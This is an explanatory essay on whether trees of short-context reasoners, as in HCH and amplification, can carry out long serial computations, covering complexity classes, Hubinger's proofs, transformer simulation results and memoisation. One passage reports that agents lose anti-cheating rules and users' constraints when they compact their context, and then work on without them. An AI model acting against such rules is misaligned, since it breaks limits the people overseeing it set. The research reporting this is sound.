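# Whether trees of short-context reasoners can simulate long serial computation

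## The question, and how a tree of short-context reasoners works

A tree of short-context reasoners is a way of organising many people, or many copies of a language model, to answer a question that none of them could work through alone. Each member reads a short text, can ask new members smaller questions, writes a short answer and then forgets everything. Researchers in AI safety and in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need, study whether such a tree can carry out a very long calculation in which every step depends on the one before.

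Suppose a computation squares a six-digit number, divides the result by a fixed six-digit number and keeps the remainder, then repeats this on the remainder for a million rounds. A person with a pencil can do one round in ten minutes. A million people working ten minutes each, none of whom has seen any earlier round, could supply enough labour. But whoever does round 500 needs the result of round 499, so working in parallel saves no time and the job takes nineteen years. This is the easy case, because each worker passes on only six digits. If each worker had to pass on a thousand-page ledger, any line of which might matter in the next round, the next worker could not read it in ten minutes.

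Two ideas in AI safety depend on trees of short-context reasoners being able to simulate long serial computation. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can split thinking, including hard thinking, into short self-contained pieces and do each piece without seeing the whole. The research organisation Ought set out to test how far this goes, in one trial by having programmers work on puzzles in ten-minute turns and pass on their notes. Amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, trains an AI model to imitate a human who can consult copies of the model. Its appeal is that the human only handles small questions, even when the whole task is too big for a person to judge. If long chains of dependent steps can't be split up this way, amplification will be limited on the tasks where a human supervisor most needs help. Such a failure would also badly damage the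 factored cognition hypothesis, but success wouldn't establish it, since much thinking may be nothing like calculation.

### Five quantities

A reasoner, or call, is one person or model instance that answers one question. Its context is all the text it can see: the question, its own working, and the answers to any questions it passes down the tree. Messages, meaning the questions and answers, therefore have to be shorter than the context. Depth is the largest number of calls nested inside one another. The number of calls measures the total work, and serial time is how long the tree takes to finish if everything that can run in parallel does.

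These quantities can differ greatly. For example, to count the primes between 1 and 1,024, a reasoner splits the range in half, gives each half to a fresh reasoner and adds the two answers. A reasoner whose range contains a single number tests whether that number is prime. The table compares this with the squaring job, in which each reasoner does one round and asks a fresh reasoner to do the rest.

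| | Counting primes up to 1,024 | A million rounds of squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Context | about a page | about a page |
| Message length | two numbers of up to four digits | six digits and a round number |
| Depth | 11 | 1,000,000 |
| Total calls | 2,047 | 1,000,000 |
| Serial time, at ten minutes a call | under two hours | nineteen years |

The prime count takes about two weeks of round-the-clock work in total, but it finishes in an afternoon because parts of it run in parallel. The squaring job can't be sped up this way because its tree is a single line.

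### HCH, weak and strong

Christiano's idealised tree has no size limit. In it, a person named Hugh can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement. In the ideal limit, amplification produces a model that perfectly imitates a human helped by that same model. This model answers as HCH would, provided the chains of sub-questions end.

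What HCH can do depends heavily on what the copies may send each other. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) distinguishes weak HCH from strong HCH. In weak HCH, messages are ordinary text, limited in length because the human has limited time to write them. In strong HCH, messages may also contain pointers, which are short labels for texts stored elsewhere. A stored text can be any length and may contain further pointers. Hugh can read it a piece at a time or pass the label on without reading any of it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* also attributes to strong HCH the use of pointers to the copies themselves. When Hugh sends a message to a copy, he gets back a reply and a pointer to that copy as it stood afterwards, so he can resume the conversation later or return to an earlier point in it.

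### What makes a computation serial

General claims about long calculations require a general model of calculation, usually the Turing machine. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that sits over one cell, and a label, drawn from a short fixed list, for what the machine is currently doing. Textbooks call this label the state, but "control state" is clearer because the state of the whole computation includes much more.

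Here is a machine with three control states (seek, carry, done) that adds one to a binary number. The head starts on the leftmost digit.

| Control state | Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next control state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 or 1 | no change | right | seek |
| seek | blank | no change | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 or blank | 1 | stay | done |

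When the machine starts on 1011, which is eleven in binary, its first four steps move the head past the last digit. The fifth moves the head back onto that digit and puts the machine in control state carry. The sixth changes the last 1 to 0, and the seventh does the same to the 1 before it. The eighth changes the original 0 to 1 and stops the machine, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

Each step is easy for a reasoner with the table, which needs only the current control state and symbol to say what happens next. Finding that state and symbol is hard because they depend on all the earlier steps. The full state after six steps is "carry, head on the third digit, tape 1010", and a worker who lacks any part of it may get the rest of the run wrong. The computation is called serial because each step needs the result of the one before it.

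Some serial-looking procedures have shortcuts. To add one to a binary number, a person can find the last 0 and flip every digit from there to the end, without carrying one digit at a time. Repeated squaring seems to be different, because nobody knows how to skip ahead when the fixed divisor is hundreds of digits long and its factors are unknown. So the interesting claim is that trees can handle computations with no known shortcut.

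Given enough tape, a Turing machine can do anything a modern computer can, so a tree that can run any Turing machine can too. Ought has a small working demonstration of something close to this. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, built a question-answering program called Affable, which stores how a person broke a question down and reuses the pattern. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that is as powerful as Turing machines. After he had worked through two tiny expressions by hand, the program could evaluate every other expression unaided, including those that loop forever. A finite amount of human work therefore covered computations of any length. It didn't reduce the amount of computation, since every step still has to be carried out.

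### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the question. Polynomial growth is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth is 2 raised to a polynomial in n.

| Class | Problems solvable in | Sample problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | Is the determinant of this matrix zero? |
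| PSPACE | polynomial memory, however long it takes | Two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. Can the first player force the formula to come out true? |
| EXP | exponential time | On an n-by-n chessboard with no limit on moves, can White force a win? |
| NEXP | exponential time with lucky guesses | A short program describes a network with exponentially many points. Can three colours paint it so that no two linked points match? |
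| R | any finite time | Is this statement about whole numbers, which uses addition but no multiplication, true? |

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates "lucky guesses" with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups, but anyone who guesses the right 300 can confirm the guess by checking 44,850 pairs. NP is the class of problems that a lucky guesser could solve in polynomial time. NEXP allows exponential time to guess and check.

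Each class in the table contains the one above it. A machine that runs for polynomial time can only touch polynomially many cells, so P lies inside PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many possible configurations, and it loops forever if it repeats one, so PSPACE lies inside EXP. A machine that can guess doesn't have to, so EXP lies inside NEXP. A deterministic machine can try every possible guess in turn, so NEXP lies inside R.

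Determining whether the containments are strict is harder. By the time hierarchy theorem, machines with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems, so P and EXP differ. The theorem goes back to a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, and a later paper by Stearns and F. C. Hennie still gives the tightest known version, according to Computational Complexity's obituary post *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026). R is strictly larger than NEXP for a similar reason. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the two steps between them, P to PSPACE or PSPACE to EXP, must be strict, but nobody has shown which.

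Any problem that an older textbook lists as open is worth rechecking after the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of solutions to open problems, though none of them brought P versus NP any closer to resolution, according to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain NP problems must be. As a by-product, deterministic machines can simulate nondeterministic ones slightly faster than before, according to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The simulation still takes close to exponential time, so the result doesn't narrow the gap between EXP and NEXP. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, according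 to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow reviewed it. Nobody has proved that EXP and NEXP differ either, because P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP, so such a proof would also show P ≠ NP. The best recent evidence that P versus PSPACE and PSPACE versus EXP remain open is Fortnow's November remark about missing techniques. Experts mostly expect the classes to differ. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that P ≠ NP at 96%, having dropped from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis fell. If one arrangement of a tree reaches PSPACE and another reaches EXP, they differ in power only if PSPACE ≠ EXP.

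### What it means for a scheme to "access" a class

Hubinger uses these classes to compare ways of training an AI model with human help. A training scheme accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, the human can follow some strategy under which every model that is optimal for the training objective answers all instances correctly. Formally, if l is the set of questions whose correct answer is yes, every optimal model M must satisfy M(x) = (x ∈ l) for every question x.

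The definition comes with three assumptions. First, the human can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing beyond it. Second, training finds an optimal model, however much computation that model needs. Third, the human may question the model during training, and only the time spent writing questions and reading answers counts toward the human's time. Without the third assumption, the human could not stay within polynomial time, because the strategies rely on the model for nearly everything. That assumption also means the definition limits each reasoner's work but not the total number of calls, so a scheme can access EXP while needing more calls than anyone could ever make.

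Access also doesn't mean that the human could check the answer. Hubinger's example is debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge. Debate reaches PSPACE under optimal play, but only NP if we count just the problems where the human can verify the result.

Some readers objected to the post's assumptions. One pointed out that people do not literally solve "all of P". Nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P, while anyone can solve a small enough puzzle from a class thought to be much harder. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed limits of time and attention. A stronger objection was that no physical machine can, in practice, solve large problems outside P. Nobody will therefore ever build the optimal model that the definition describes, and an argument that the optimal model is safe does not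 show that the model someone trains is safe. Hubinger accepted most of this. He replied that one then needs guarantees that hold away from the optimum, and he treated the proofs as something like analogies for how powerful each scheme could be. That seems reasonable. The proofs can show that a way of splitting up a problem works in principle, which is worth knowing before anyone tries to build it.

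The results are also lower bounds, so later proofs can raise them. Hubinger first proved that amplification with weak HCH accesses PSPACE. A follow-up the same year, Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), raised that to EXP. It still used plain-text messages of limited length and a human who works in polynomial time, and changed only the questions that the human asks.

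## Passing the whole state from one call to the next

The most direct way to run a long computation on short contexts is to write the whole state into the question. A reasoner reads the state, computes one or a few steps, and passes the new state to a fresh reasoner as the next question. No reasoner needs the history, because the state holds everything the rest of the computation depends on.

Take the adding machine from the previous section. After six steps it is in control state carry, with its head on the third digit of 1010. A question can list the task, the control state, the tape to the left of the head, the symbol under the head, and the tape to the right:

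`add one to 1011 : carry : 10 : 1 : 0`

The reasoner looks up "carry" and 1 in the machine's table, writes a 0, moves the head left, and asks:

`add one to 1011 : carry : 1 : 0 : 00`

The call that gets this question changes the 0 under the head to a 1 and reports that the machine has stopped with 1100 on its tape.

The more steps each call does before handing over, the fewer tokens go to copying the state, but the longer each context must be. Suppose the state takes 1,000 tokens to write out (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write), and the computation has a million steps that take one token each. Handing over after every step means copying the state a million times, which takes a billion tokens. Handing over every 1,000 steps takes about two million tokens in all, and no context exceeds about 3,000. Handing over every 100,000 steps roughly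 halves that total but needs contexts of about 102,000 tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) takes the middle course, in which the work between handovers is about as long as the state itself, so the total text stays proportional to the number of steps and each context stays proportional to the state.

### The proof that weak HCH accesses PSPACE

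Hubinger's 2020 proof turns state passing into a strategy for the human in amplification. Take any problem in PSPACE. Some Turing machine solves it with polynomial memory and always stops. Hubinger's questions have the form p:s:L:x:R, where p is the original problem, s the control state, L the tape to the left of the head, x the symbol under it and R the tape to the right. The human follows two rules:

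- Given p alone, ask the model about the machine's starting position and repeat its answer.
- Given p:s:L:x:R, carry out one step. If the machine has accepted or rejected, give that as the answer. Otherwise ask the model about the new position and repeat its answer.

(Hubinger starts the machine on a blank tape and carries p alongside. The machine has to read p somewhere, so it is simplest to write p on the tape at the start, which adds only n symbols.)

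Each call takes polynomial time. Looking up the right row of the table takes a fixed amount of time because the table does not grow with the problem, and the answer is a single yes or no. The only steps that take longer as the problem grows are copying p, which has length n, and copying L and R, which stay polynomial in length because the machine uses polynomial memory.

The correctness argument starts from the training objective. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's answer. The average runs over a distribution that gives every question some chance of coming up. The penalty reaches zero only if

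M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q,

where H(q, M) is the human's answer to q with the model's help. The words "every question" matter here. If training never covered positions halfway through a run, nothing would fix the model's answers there, and the answer to p depends on all of them.

The rest is an induction on the number of steps left. If the machine is about to stop, the human can see the outcome, so the model, which matches the human, answers correctly. Now suppose the model is right about every position with fewer than i steps to go. When there are i steps to go, the human does one step, asks the model about the resulting position, and repeats its answer, which is correct by assumption. Since the model matches the human, it is also right about positions with i steps to go. It is therefore right for any finite number of steps, including the whole run.

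The argument fails for a machine that never stops. If the machine cycles through the same positions forever, a model satisfies the equation whether it answers "accept" to all of them or "reject" to all of them.

The proof uses the assumption of polynomial memory only where L and R are copied. The number of steps must be finite, but the proof doesn't otherwise depend on it. For example, a machine that counts in binary until it fills a 100-cell tape takes more than 10³⁰ steps, but a question about any of its positions needs only about 100 symbols in addition to the original problem.

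If the machine needed exponential memory, a polynomial-time human could not write its whole state into a question. Passing the whole state also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because one machine with polynomial memory could run the entire chain of calls, storing only the current question and its working. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger reaches EXP by having the human ask about one piece of the state at a time.

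### Chains and trees

In Hubinger's proof, each reasoner calls the next and waits for its answer, so the calls form a chain. A million steps at 100 steps per call gives a chain 10,000 calls deep. Each waiting reasoner only has to repeat the answer when it arrives. Programmers call this a tail call, and many programming languages discard the waiting caller. If the waiting reasoners are kept, each with a 500-word state, the chain stores five million words.

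Whether that matters depends on where the text is stored. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, distinguish local space, the length of the longest single context, from global space, the total length of all open contexts. A model only has to attend to the active context, and the waiting ones can be kept in ordinary storage. They also proved, using tail calls, that a fixed depth of nesting is enough to run any computation whose memory fits in the context. The total text stays proportional to the running time.

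The alternative is a tree in which calls return states instead of final answers. Each leaf receives a state, runs b steps and returns the new state. A manager puts its starting state to one leaf, passes what comes back to another leaf, and carries on until k leaves have run, then returns the last state. A manager one level up does the same with k lower managers. With d levels of managers, the tree runs

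T = b · k^d

steps. For a million steps with b = 100 and k = 10, the tree needs 10,000 leaves, so d = 4. The managers number 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111, and the tree is five calls deep including the leaf.

This saves no serial time. Every leaf after the first needs the state that the previous leaf returned, so only one leaf can work at a time. At ten minutes a call, the leaves take 69 days. The managers work between leaves, so if each manager spends ten minutes in total, they add nearly eight days.

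The tree does keep nesting shallow, because its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Squaring the number of leaves only doubles the number of manager levels. With k = 2 and one step per leaf, the 10³⁰-step counter needs only about 100 levels, though no real tree could make 10³⁰ leaf calls.

In Hubinger's chain, only the question has to hold a state, and the answer is one word. In the tree, the answers are states too, so both must fit in the context. The tree also requires choosing the number of steps in advance. The simple fix is to choose a generous number and treat a stopped machine as staying in the same state. Yang and colleagues also use this convention for stopped machines in their proofs.

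The choice of k trades managers against context. Here are the options for 10,000 leaves and a 500-word state, when each manager keeps its starting state and every state that comes back:

| Children per manager (k) | Levels of managers | Number of managers | Words of state per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 9,999 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 2 | 101 | 50,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | about 5 million |

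A manager that keeps all k returned states needs roughly k times the room of one that keeps only the latest. A language model's context normally only grows. The basic system that Yang and colleagues define appends each answer to the parent's context, so the states accumulate unless another mechanism clears them. Keeping the old states lets a manager rerun a suspicious stretch of the computation without starting over, but if one state fills half the context, a manager that keeps them all cannot supervise even two children.

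### Transformers that simulate a Turing machine

A single language model can also pass state to itself through its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. A transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, writes one token at a time and can look back only as far as its context window reaches. Early proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines used a window as long as the machine's whole run. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes later constructions that cut the window to the size of the machine's memory. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) does this by training the model to erase intermediate working that it no longer needs.

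The sharpest result on overhead for a transformer of fixed size comes from Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*. Suppose a machine has m tapes and uses s cells of memory. Let h be the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each pick out earlier text to read, counted across all its layers. Li and Wang proved that a transformer can simulate the machine with a window of s + 1 tokens, writing on the order of

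s^(6m/h)

tokens for each step of the machine. Neither the number of parameters nor their precision grows with the problem.

The construction treats the window as a queue. Each new token joins at the rear and the oldest drops off the front, so the model can preserve a tape by copying it forward and changing one symbol along the way. With a single queue, reaching the cell next to the head can require copying the entire tape, so the construction in the pair's earlier *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) needed about s tokens for every machine step.

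Li and Wang reduce this overhead by splitting each tape at the head into two stacks and storing each stack in several levels of queues, each level much longer than the one below it. Symbols near the head sit in the shortest queues. When a short queue fills up, the model moves half of its contents to the next level. Moves between long queues take a lot of computation, but they happen so rarely that the average overhead stays low.

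For a two-tape machine with a million cells, three levels of queues need 36 heads and use on the order of 100 tokens per step, compared with about a million for one queue. With 6,000 heads, which Li and Wang say is within the range of modern models, the factor s^(6m/h) is at most 2 for any memory up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells.

Zhou and Lu shrink the window further by running the same layers L times for each token. This divides both the window and the number of tokens by L, up to a limit. In the million-cell example, L = 50 would give a window of roughly 20,000 tokens and about two tokens per step. The model's stored internal values together still hold all million cells, and the construction assumes that these values are loaded correctly before the run begins.

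These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku search procedure, which fills in a cell, continues, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Some models wrote a summary of the solver's state after every 512 tokens of working and continued from the summary alone. With six layers, these models learned the procedure well, while models of the same size that kept all their working in context did badly on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens.

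A larger summarising model trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which need one to nine million tokens each. At 512 tokens per stretch, each of these puzzles takes roughly 2,000 to 17,600 handovers in a row.

This is the best evidence here that a trained model can pass state over a very long run. The case is favourable, though, because a hard Sudoku takes more steps than an easy one but no more memory, and the training examples showed the model exactly what belongs in the summary.

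### How state passing fails

The simplest failure occurs when the state outgrows the context. In Li and Wang's theorem the window grows with the machine's memory, and Hubinger's polynomial-time human may likewise read longer questions as the problems get longer. Real reasoners have a fixed context limit. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, proved that a transformer that summarises long inputs, with a fixed window and fixed precision, can do no more than a machine with a constant amount of memory. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so the system has finitely many states. However it is trained, it cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical, or whether an addition of arbitrarily long binary numbers is correct.

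Even ordinary programs can exceed this limit. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 17 bits. A program that uses one gigabyte of memory, as many laptop programs do, would need close to half a billion tokens to write out its state once.

The same team also showed that much depends on how the system feeds text to the model. If the system takes tokens from the front of a stored text and appends each new token to the end, instead of summarising, a window of two tokens is enough to run any machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. The stored text can be far longer than the window, so most of the state is outside the model's window at any time.

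The other failure is a state that fits but lacks something needed later. This is avoidable with a Turing machine, because its definition specifies exactly what the state contains. Most tasks have no such specification. *InftyThink+* (2026), which studies models that reason in rounds and summarise between them, requires each summary to fit the budget and still support correct reasoning afterwards, so the model has to guess what the later reasoning will need.

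Software agents have to make this guess whenever they run long enough to fill their context. They usually do it through compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Agents often compact before they have to, because models reason less well as their input grows. Whatever the summary leaves out is lost to the model for the rest of that session (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

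The losses can be large. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers put 2,000 pharmacology facts into the context of Anthropic's Claude and compressed them nearly 37-fold, into a summary of about 3,000 characters. When asked about 20 random facts from the set, the model answered 8 correctly and reported that the information was gone for the other 12. Twenty questions give only a rough estimate, but 40% is surprisingly high for a summary with about 1.5 characters per fact. Perhaps the model could already answer some of the questions without the summary. A relay is safer when a reasoner can tell that part of the state is missing than when it continues with a plausible substitute.

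Rules about how to do the work are especially easy to lose, since an agent can make progress without them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined agents on ProgramBench, whose tasks had three rules against cheating: no copying the reference program, no using the internet, and no unoriginal implementations. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and the losses grew with each further compaction, though models differed a lot. The agents kept the goal and their progress because they could reread their files, but the rules existed only in the context, so dropping a rule from the summary removed it for good.

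A benchmark that scores only the finished program may miss such a loss. Users' standing instructions can be lost in the same way. In one example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary omits the user's constraint and describes the job only as deleting promotional and spam emails. The researchers propose extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary, so that nobody has to decide at each handover whether they still matter.

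## Recomputing the state piece by piece when it is too long to pass

When the state is too long to fit in a message, the tree may not need to pass it between calls. It can instead use cell-by-cell recomputation, in which each call computes one small piece of the state at one step from a few pieces at the previous step. The call gets those pieces from fresh calls, which work the same way, back to the start of the run, where every piece comes from the original question.

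We can picture the run as a table with one row per time step and one column per tape cell. Here are the last five rows for the machine that adds one to 1011. The word in brackets marks the cell under the head and gives the control state.

| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | blank (seek) |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (carry) | blank |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 (carry) | 0 | blank |
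| 7 | 1 | 0 (carry) | 0 | 0 | blank |
| 8 | 1 | 1 (done) | 0 | 0 | blank |

Each entry depends only on the entry directly above it and the ones to the left and right of that entry, because a cell changes only when the head is on it and the head moves at most one cell per step. For example, at step 6, cells 1, 2 and 3 hold 1, 0 and "1 (carry)". A machine in carry that reads a 1 moves left, so at step 7 the head is on cell 2, whose entry becomes "0 (carry)". A reasoner needs only those three entries and the machine's rules to get this right, however wide the table is.

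No call ever holds a whole row. The thousand-page ledger described earlier can be recomputed the same way if each line depends on only a few lines from the round before. If a round needs the total of all the lines, someone has to break that round into smaller steps first. This is never necessary with a Turing machine, because its steps are already small enough.

### The proof that weak HCH accesses EXP

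Hubinger uses this idea in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, part of which he worked out with Sam Eisenstat. He had already proved the same result for market making, a different training proposal, and he reused the human's strategy from that proof. A reader of his first post had also sketched a version in which the human asks whether a given cell held a given symbol at a given time, and whether the head was there.

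Hubinger counts positions from the head, so position −1 is the cell to its left and position 1 is the cell to its right. Below, p is the original problem, i is a number of steps, and j is a position.

| Question | What it asks | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| p | Does the machine accept? | p:f, where f is a number of steps by which the machine must have stopped |
| p:0 | Control state and symbol under the head at the start | none |
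| p:i | The same after i steps | p:i−1, p:i−1:−1 and p:i−1:1 |
| p:0:j | Symbol at position j at the start | none |
| p:i:j | The same after i steps | p:i−1 and, unless the head has just left that cell, p:i−1:j+h |

Here h is the head's move in step i (−1, 0 or 1). It appears because positions are relative to the head. If the head moves one cell left, a cell now three places to its right was two places to its right before the move.

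For the adding machine, the human who gets p:7 asks the three questions about step 6 and receives "carry, 1", then 0 for the left neighbour and 0 for the right. Under the rules, the machine writes a 0, moves left and stays in carry, so the human answers "carry, 0", which matches the table.

The post has an error in the last kind of question. When j + h = 0, the cell is the one the head has just left, and Hubinger has the human repeat the symbol that p:i−1 reported, which is the symbol from before the machine wrote over it. In the adding machine, the question p:6:1 is about the last digit after six steps. The posted rule gives 1, but the machine has just changed that digit to 0. The human already knows the control state and the old symbol, so they can look up what the machine wrote and report that instead. With that change, the proof works.

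The questions stay short because the number of digits in a number grows only logarithmically with its size. A machine for a problem in EXP stops within exponentially many steps, so the step number has only polynomially many digits. Hubinger sets f to c₁ + c₂e^(c₃n^c₄), choosing constants large enough that f exceeds the machine's running time on every input. The positions also have only polynomially many digits, because they start at −1 or 1 and shift by at most one for each step back.

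A run of 10³⁰ steps may fill a tape with 10³⁰ symbols, but a question about any cell needs only p and two numbers of at most 31 digits. The answer is a symbol, sometimes with a control state. Each reasoner copies p, subtracts one from i, and looks up one row of the machine's rules. The proof relies on the problem being in EXP only to keep these numbers short. If the machine needed 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the step number would have about 2ⁿ digits, too many for a polynomial-time human to read.

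To get the answer, the human asks p:f and reports whether the control state is accept or reject. Since a stopped machine stays as it is, any f past the end gives the same result. A loose f doesn't affect the theorem, but in practice it adds rows to the table. Someone who doesn't know the running time could ask about steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the answer shows that the machine has stopped. If the output is longer than a yes or no, the human can ask for its cells one at a time at the final step, so the output has to fit in one context only if a single reader wants all of it.

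Correctness follows by induction on the step number. For state passing, the induction was on the number of steps remaining, so it failed for machines that never stop. Here each sub-question is about an earlier step, so every chain of questions reaches step 0. The answer to p:i is therefore fixed for every i, even if the machine runs forever, and only the final yes or no requires the machine to stop. An optimal model matches the human on every question, so by induction it gets the whole table right.

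### The same result for language models

Yang and colleagues proved the equivalent for models that can call themselves. Their Theorem 1 concerns any computation that takes T steps on an input of length n. A fixed transformer with recursive calls can carry it out while no context grows beyond

n + O(log T)

tokens, where O(log T) means at most a constant times the logarithm of T. A run that is exponentially long in some number S therefore needs a context that grows only in proportion to n + S. A model that keeps all its working in a single context would need room for the whole run.

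Their proof uses five routines, each of which sees the input x along with its own arguments:

- STATE(t) returns the control state after t steps. It calls STATE(t−1) and SYMBOL(t−1) and looks up the transition.
- POS(t) returns the head's position, which is POS(t−1) plus the last move.
- CELL(t, p) returns the symbol in cell p. If the head was elsewhere at step t−1, the answer is CELL(t−1, p). Otherwise it is whatever the machine has just written there.
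- SYMBOL(t) finds the head with POS(t) and then reads that cell with CELL.
- RUN(t) checks whether the machine has stopped after t steps. If so, it returns accept or reject, and if not, it calls RUN(t+1).

Unlike Hubinger, they number the cells from a fixed starting point, so the tree has to compute the head's position, but CELL(0, p) can simply read the input. RUN needs no limit on the running time, because it starts at step 0 and moves forward until the machine stops.

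Each routine makes a handful of calls and keeps only their short answers, which are control states, symbols and positions. For a run of 10³⁰ steps, a step number takes about 100 binary digits, so a context needs perhaps a few hundred tokens beyond the input. But recursion doesn't help a call that has to find one fact in an input document longer than its context. Yang and colleagues point out that such a call needs another way to fetch the relevant part.

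Keeping contexts short requires very deep nesting. STATE(t) waits for STATE(t−1), which waits for STATE(t−2), and so on, so the calls nest about T deep. For a run of 10³⁰ steps, about 10³⁰ contexts would be waiting in storage at once. The result depends on this depth, because the same paper proves that recursion with a constant depth of nesting can do no more than summarising can.

The paper also gives a proof using games. Each call holds a position in a two-player game and uses further calls to determine whether each of the two possible next positions is a win for the first player. It combines the answers with "or" when the first player is to move and "and" when the second is. By a 1981 theorem of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, any computation of exponential length can be turned into such a game with short positions.

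The table of cells shows why this is plausible. One player claims that an entry holds a certain symbol, and says which symbols in the three entries above would produce it. The opponent picks whichever of those three claims looks false, and they repeat this for the chosen entry. After at most T rounds they reach the input, where the last claim can be checked directly.

### Why the number of calls explodes

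Neither theorem limits the number of calls. Suppose a reasoner wants one entry after 20 steps, each entry depends on three above it, and nobody stores any answers. The first call makes three calls, those make nine, and the total is

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3²⁰ = 5,230,176,601.

Yet nearly all of these calls repeat work done by other calls. Only three entries one step back can affect the answer, five entries two steps back, and 41 entries 20 steps back. Counting the answer itself, that makes 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 41 = 21² = 441 distinct entries.

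| Steps | Distinct entries | Calls if nobody stores answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 364 |
| 10 | 121 | 88,573 |
| 20 | 441 | 5,230,176,601 |
| 1,000 | 1,002,001 | about 2 × 10⁴⁷⁷ |

The repetition is heaviest in the middle columns because more routes through the table lead there. The tree looks up the starting symbol in the same column as the final entry about 377 million times, and the symbols at the far left and far right once each. At ten minutes a call, the 20-step computation takes 99,000 years of labour.

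In all the published schemes, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of steps, though at different rates. In Hubinger's, p:i asks three sub-questions and p:i:j at most two, so the total grows about 2.4-fold with each step and can reach 93 million calls after 20 steps. The human could make fewer calls by asking p:i−1 first, seeing which way the head moves, and then asking only about the neighbour it moves to. That lowers the maximum to about two million calls, but the maximum still doubles with every step. Yang and colleagues bound the calls in their version by a constant times 4 to the power T. When T is exponential in the context length, the bound is doubly exponential.

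Recomputation makes many calls but needs little storage. If the calls run one after another, at most 21 of the 5.2 billion are open at once, each with a few short answers in its context.

### Storing answers

Memoisation means storing each answer when a call first works it out, then looking it up whenever the same question recurs. In the 20-step example, the reasoners then work out 441 entries, using one call for each. They still ask 1,201 questions, but 760 of these are repeats that need only a lookup. The work takes three days of labour.

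Programmers have long used this trick, which can make a computation much faster. *Simulation of Two-Way Pushdown Automata Revisited* (2013) returns to a theorem that Stephen Cook proved in the early 1970s. The theorem is about a simple machine that can move back and forth over its input and has a stack, a pile of notes where only the top one is visible. Some of these machines take exponential time if they run as designed, but an ordinary computer can do the same job in linear time by storing intermediate results.

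The stack works much like the pile of waiting calls in a tree. What the machine does before it uncovers the next note depends only on its control state, its place in the input and the note on top. These have few combinations, so the computer works out each one once and reuses the result. Donald Knuth took the idea from Cook's theorem and used it to find a linear-time method of searching a text for a pattern.

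The remaining problem is storing the answers. Reasoners don't retain them between calls, and a context that held them all would be as long as the table, so they have to be stored outside the calls, for instance by the program that delivers questions. Before starting a fresh reasoner, the program checks whether it already has an answer to that exact question and, if so, returns it. The reasoner that asked doesn't need to be told whether the answer was stored or newly computed.

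Yang and colleagues leave memoisation out of their basic model, but they suggest it as a way to cut the running time from doubly to singly exponential. They mention storing the results of STATE externally. That alone wouldn't be enough, because POS(t) calls POS(t−1) twice, once directly and once through SYMBOL, so its running time would still double with every step. The results of POS and CELL must also be stored.

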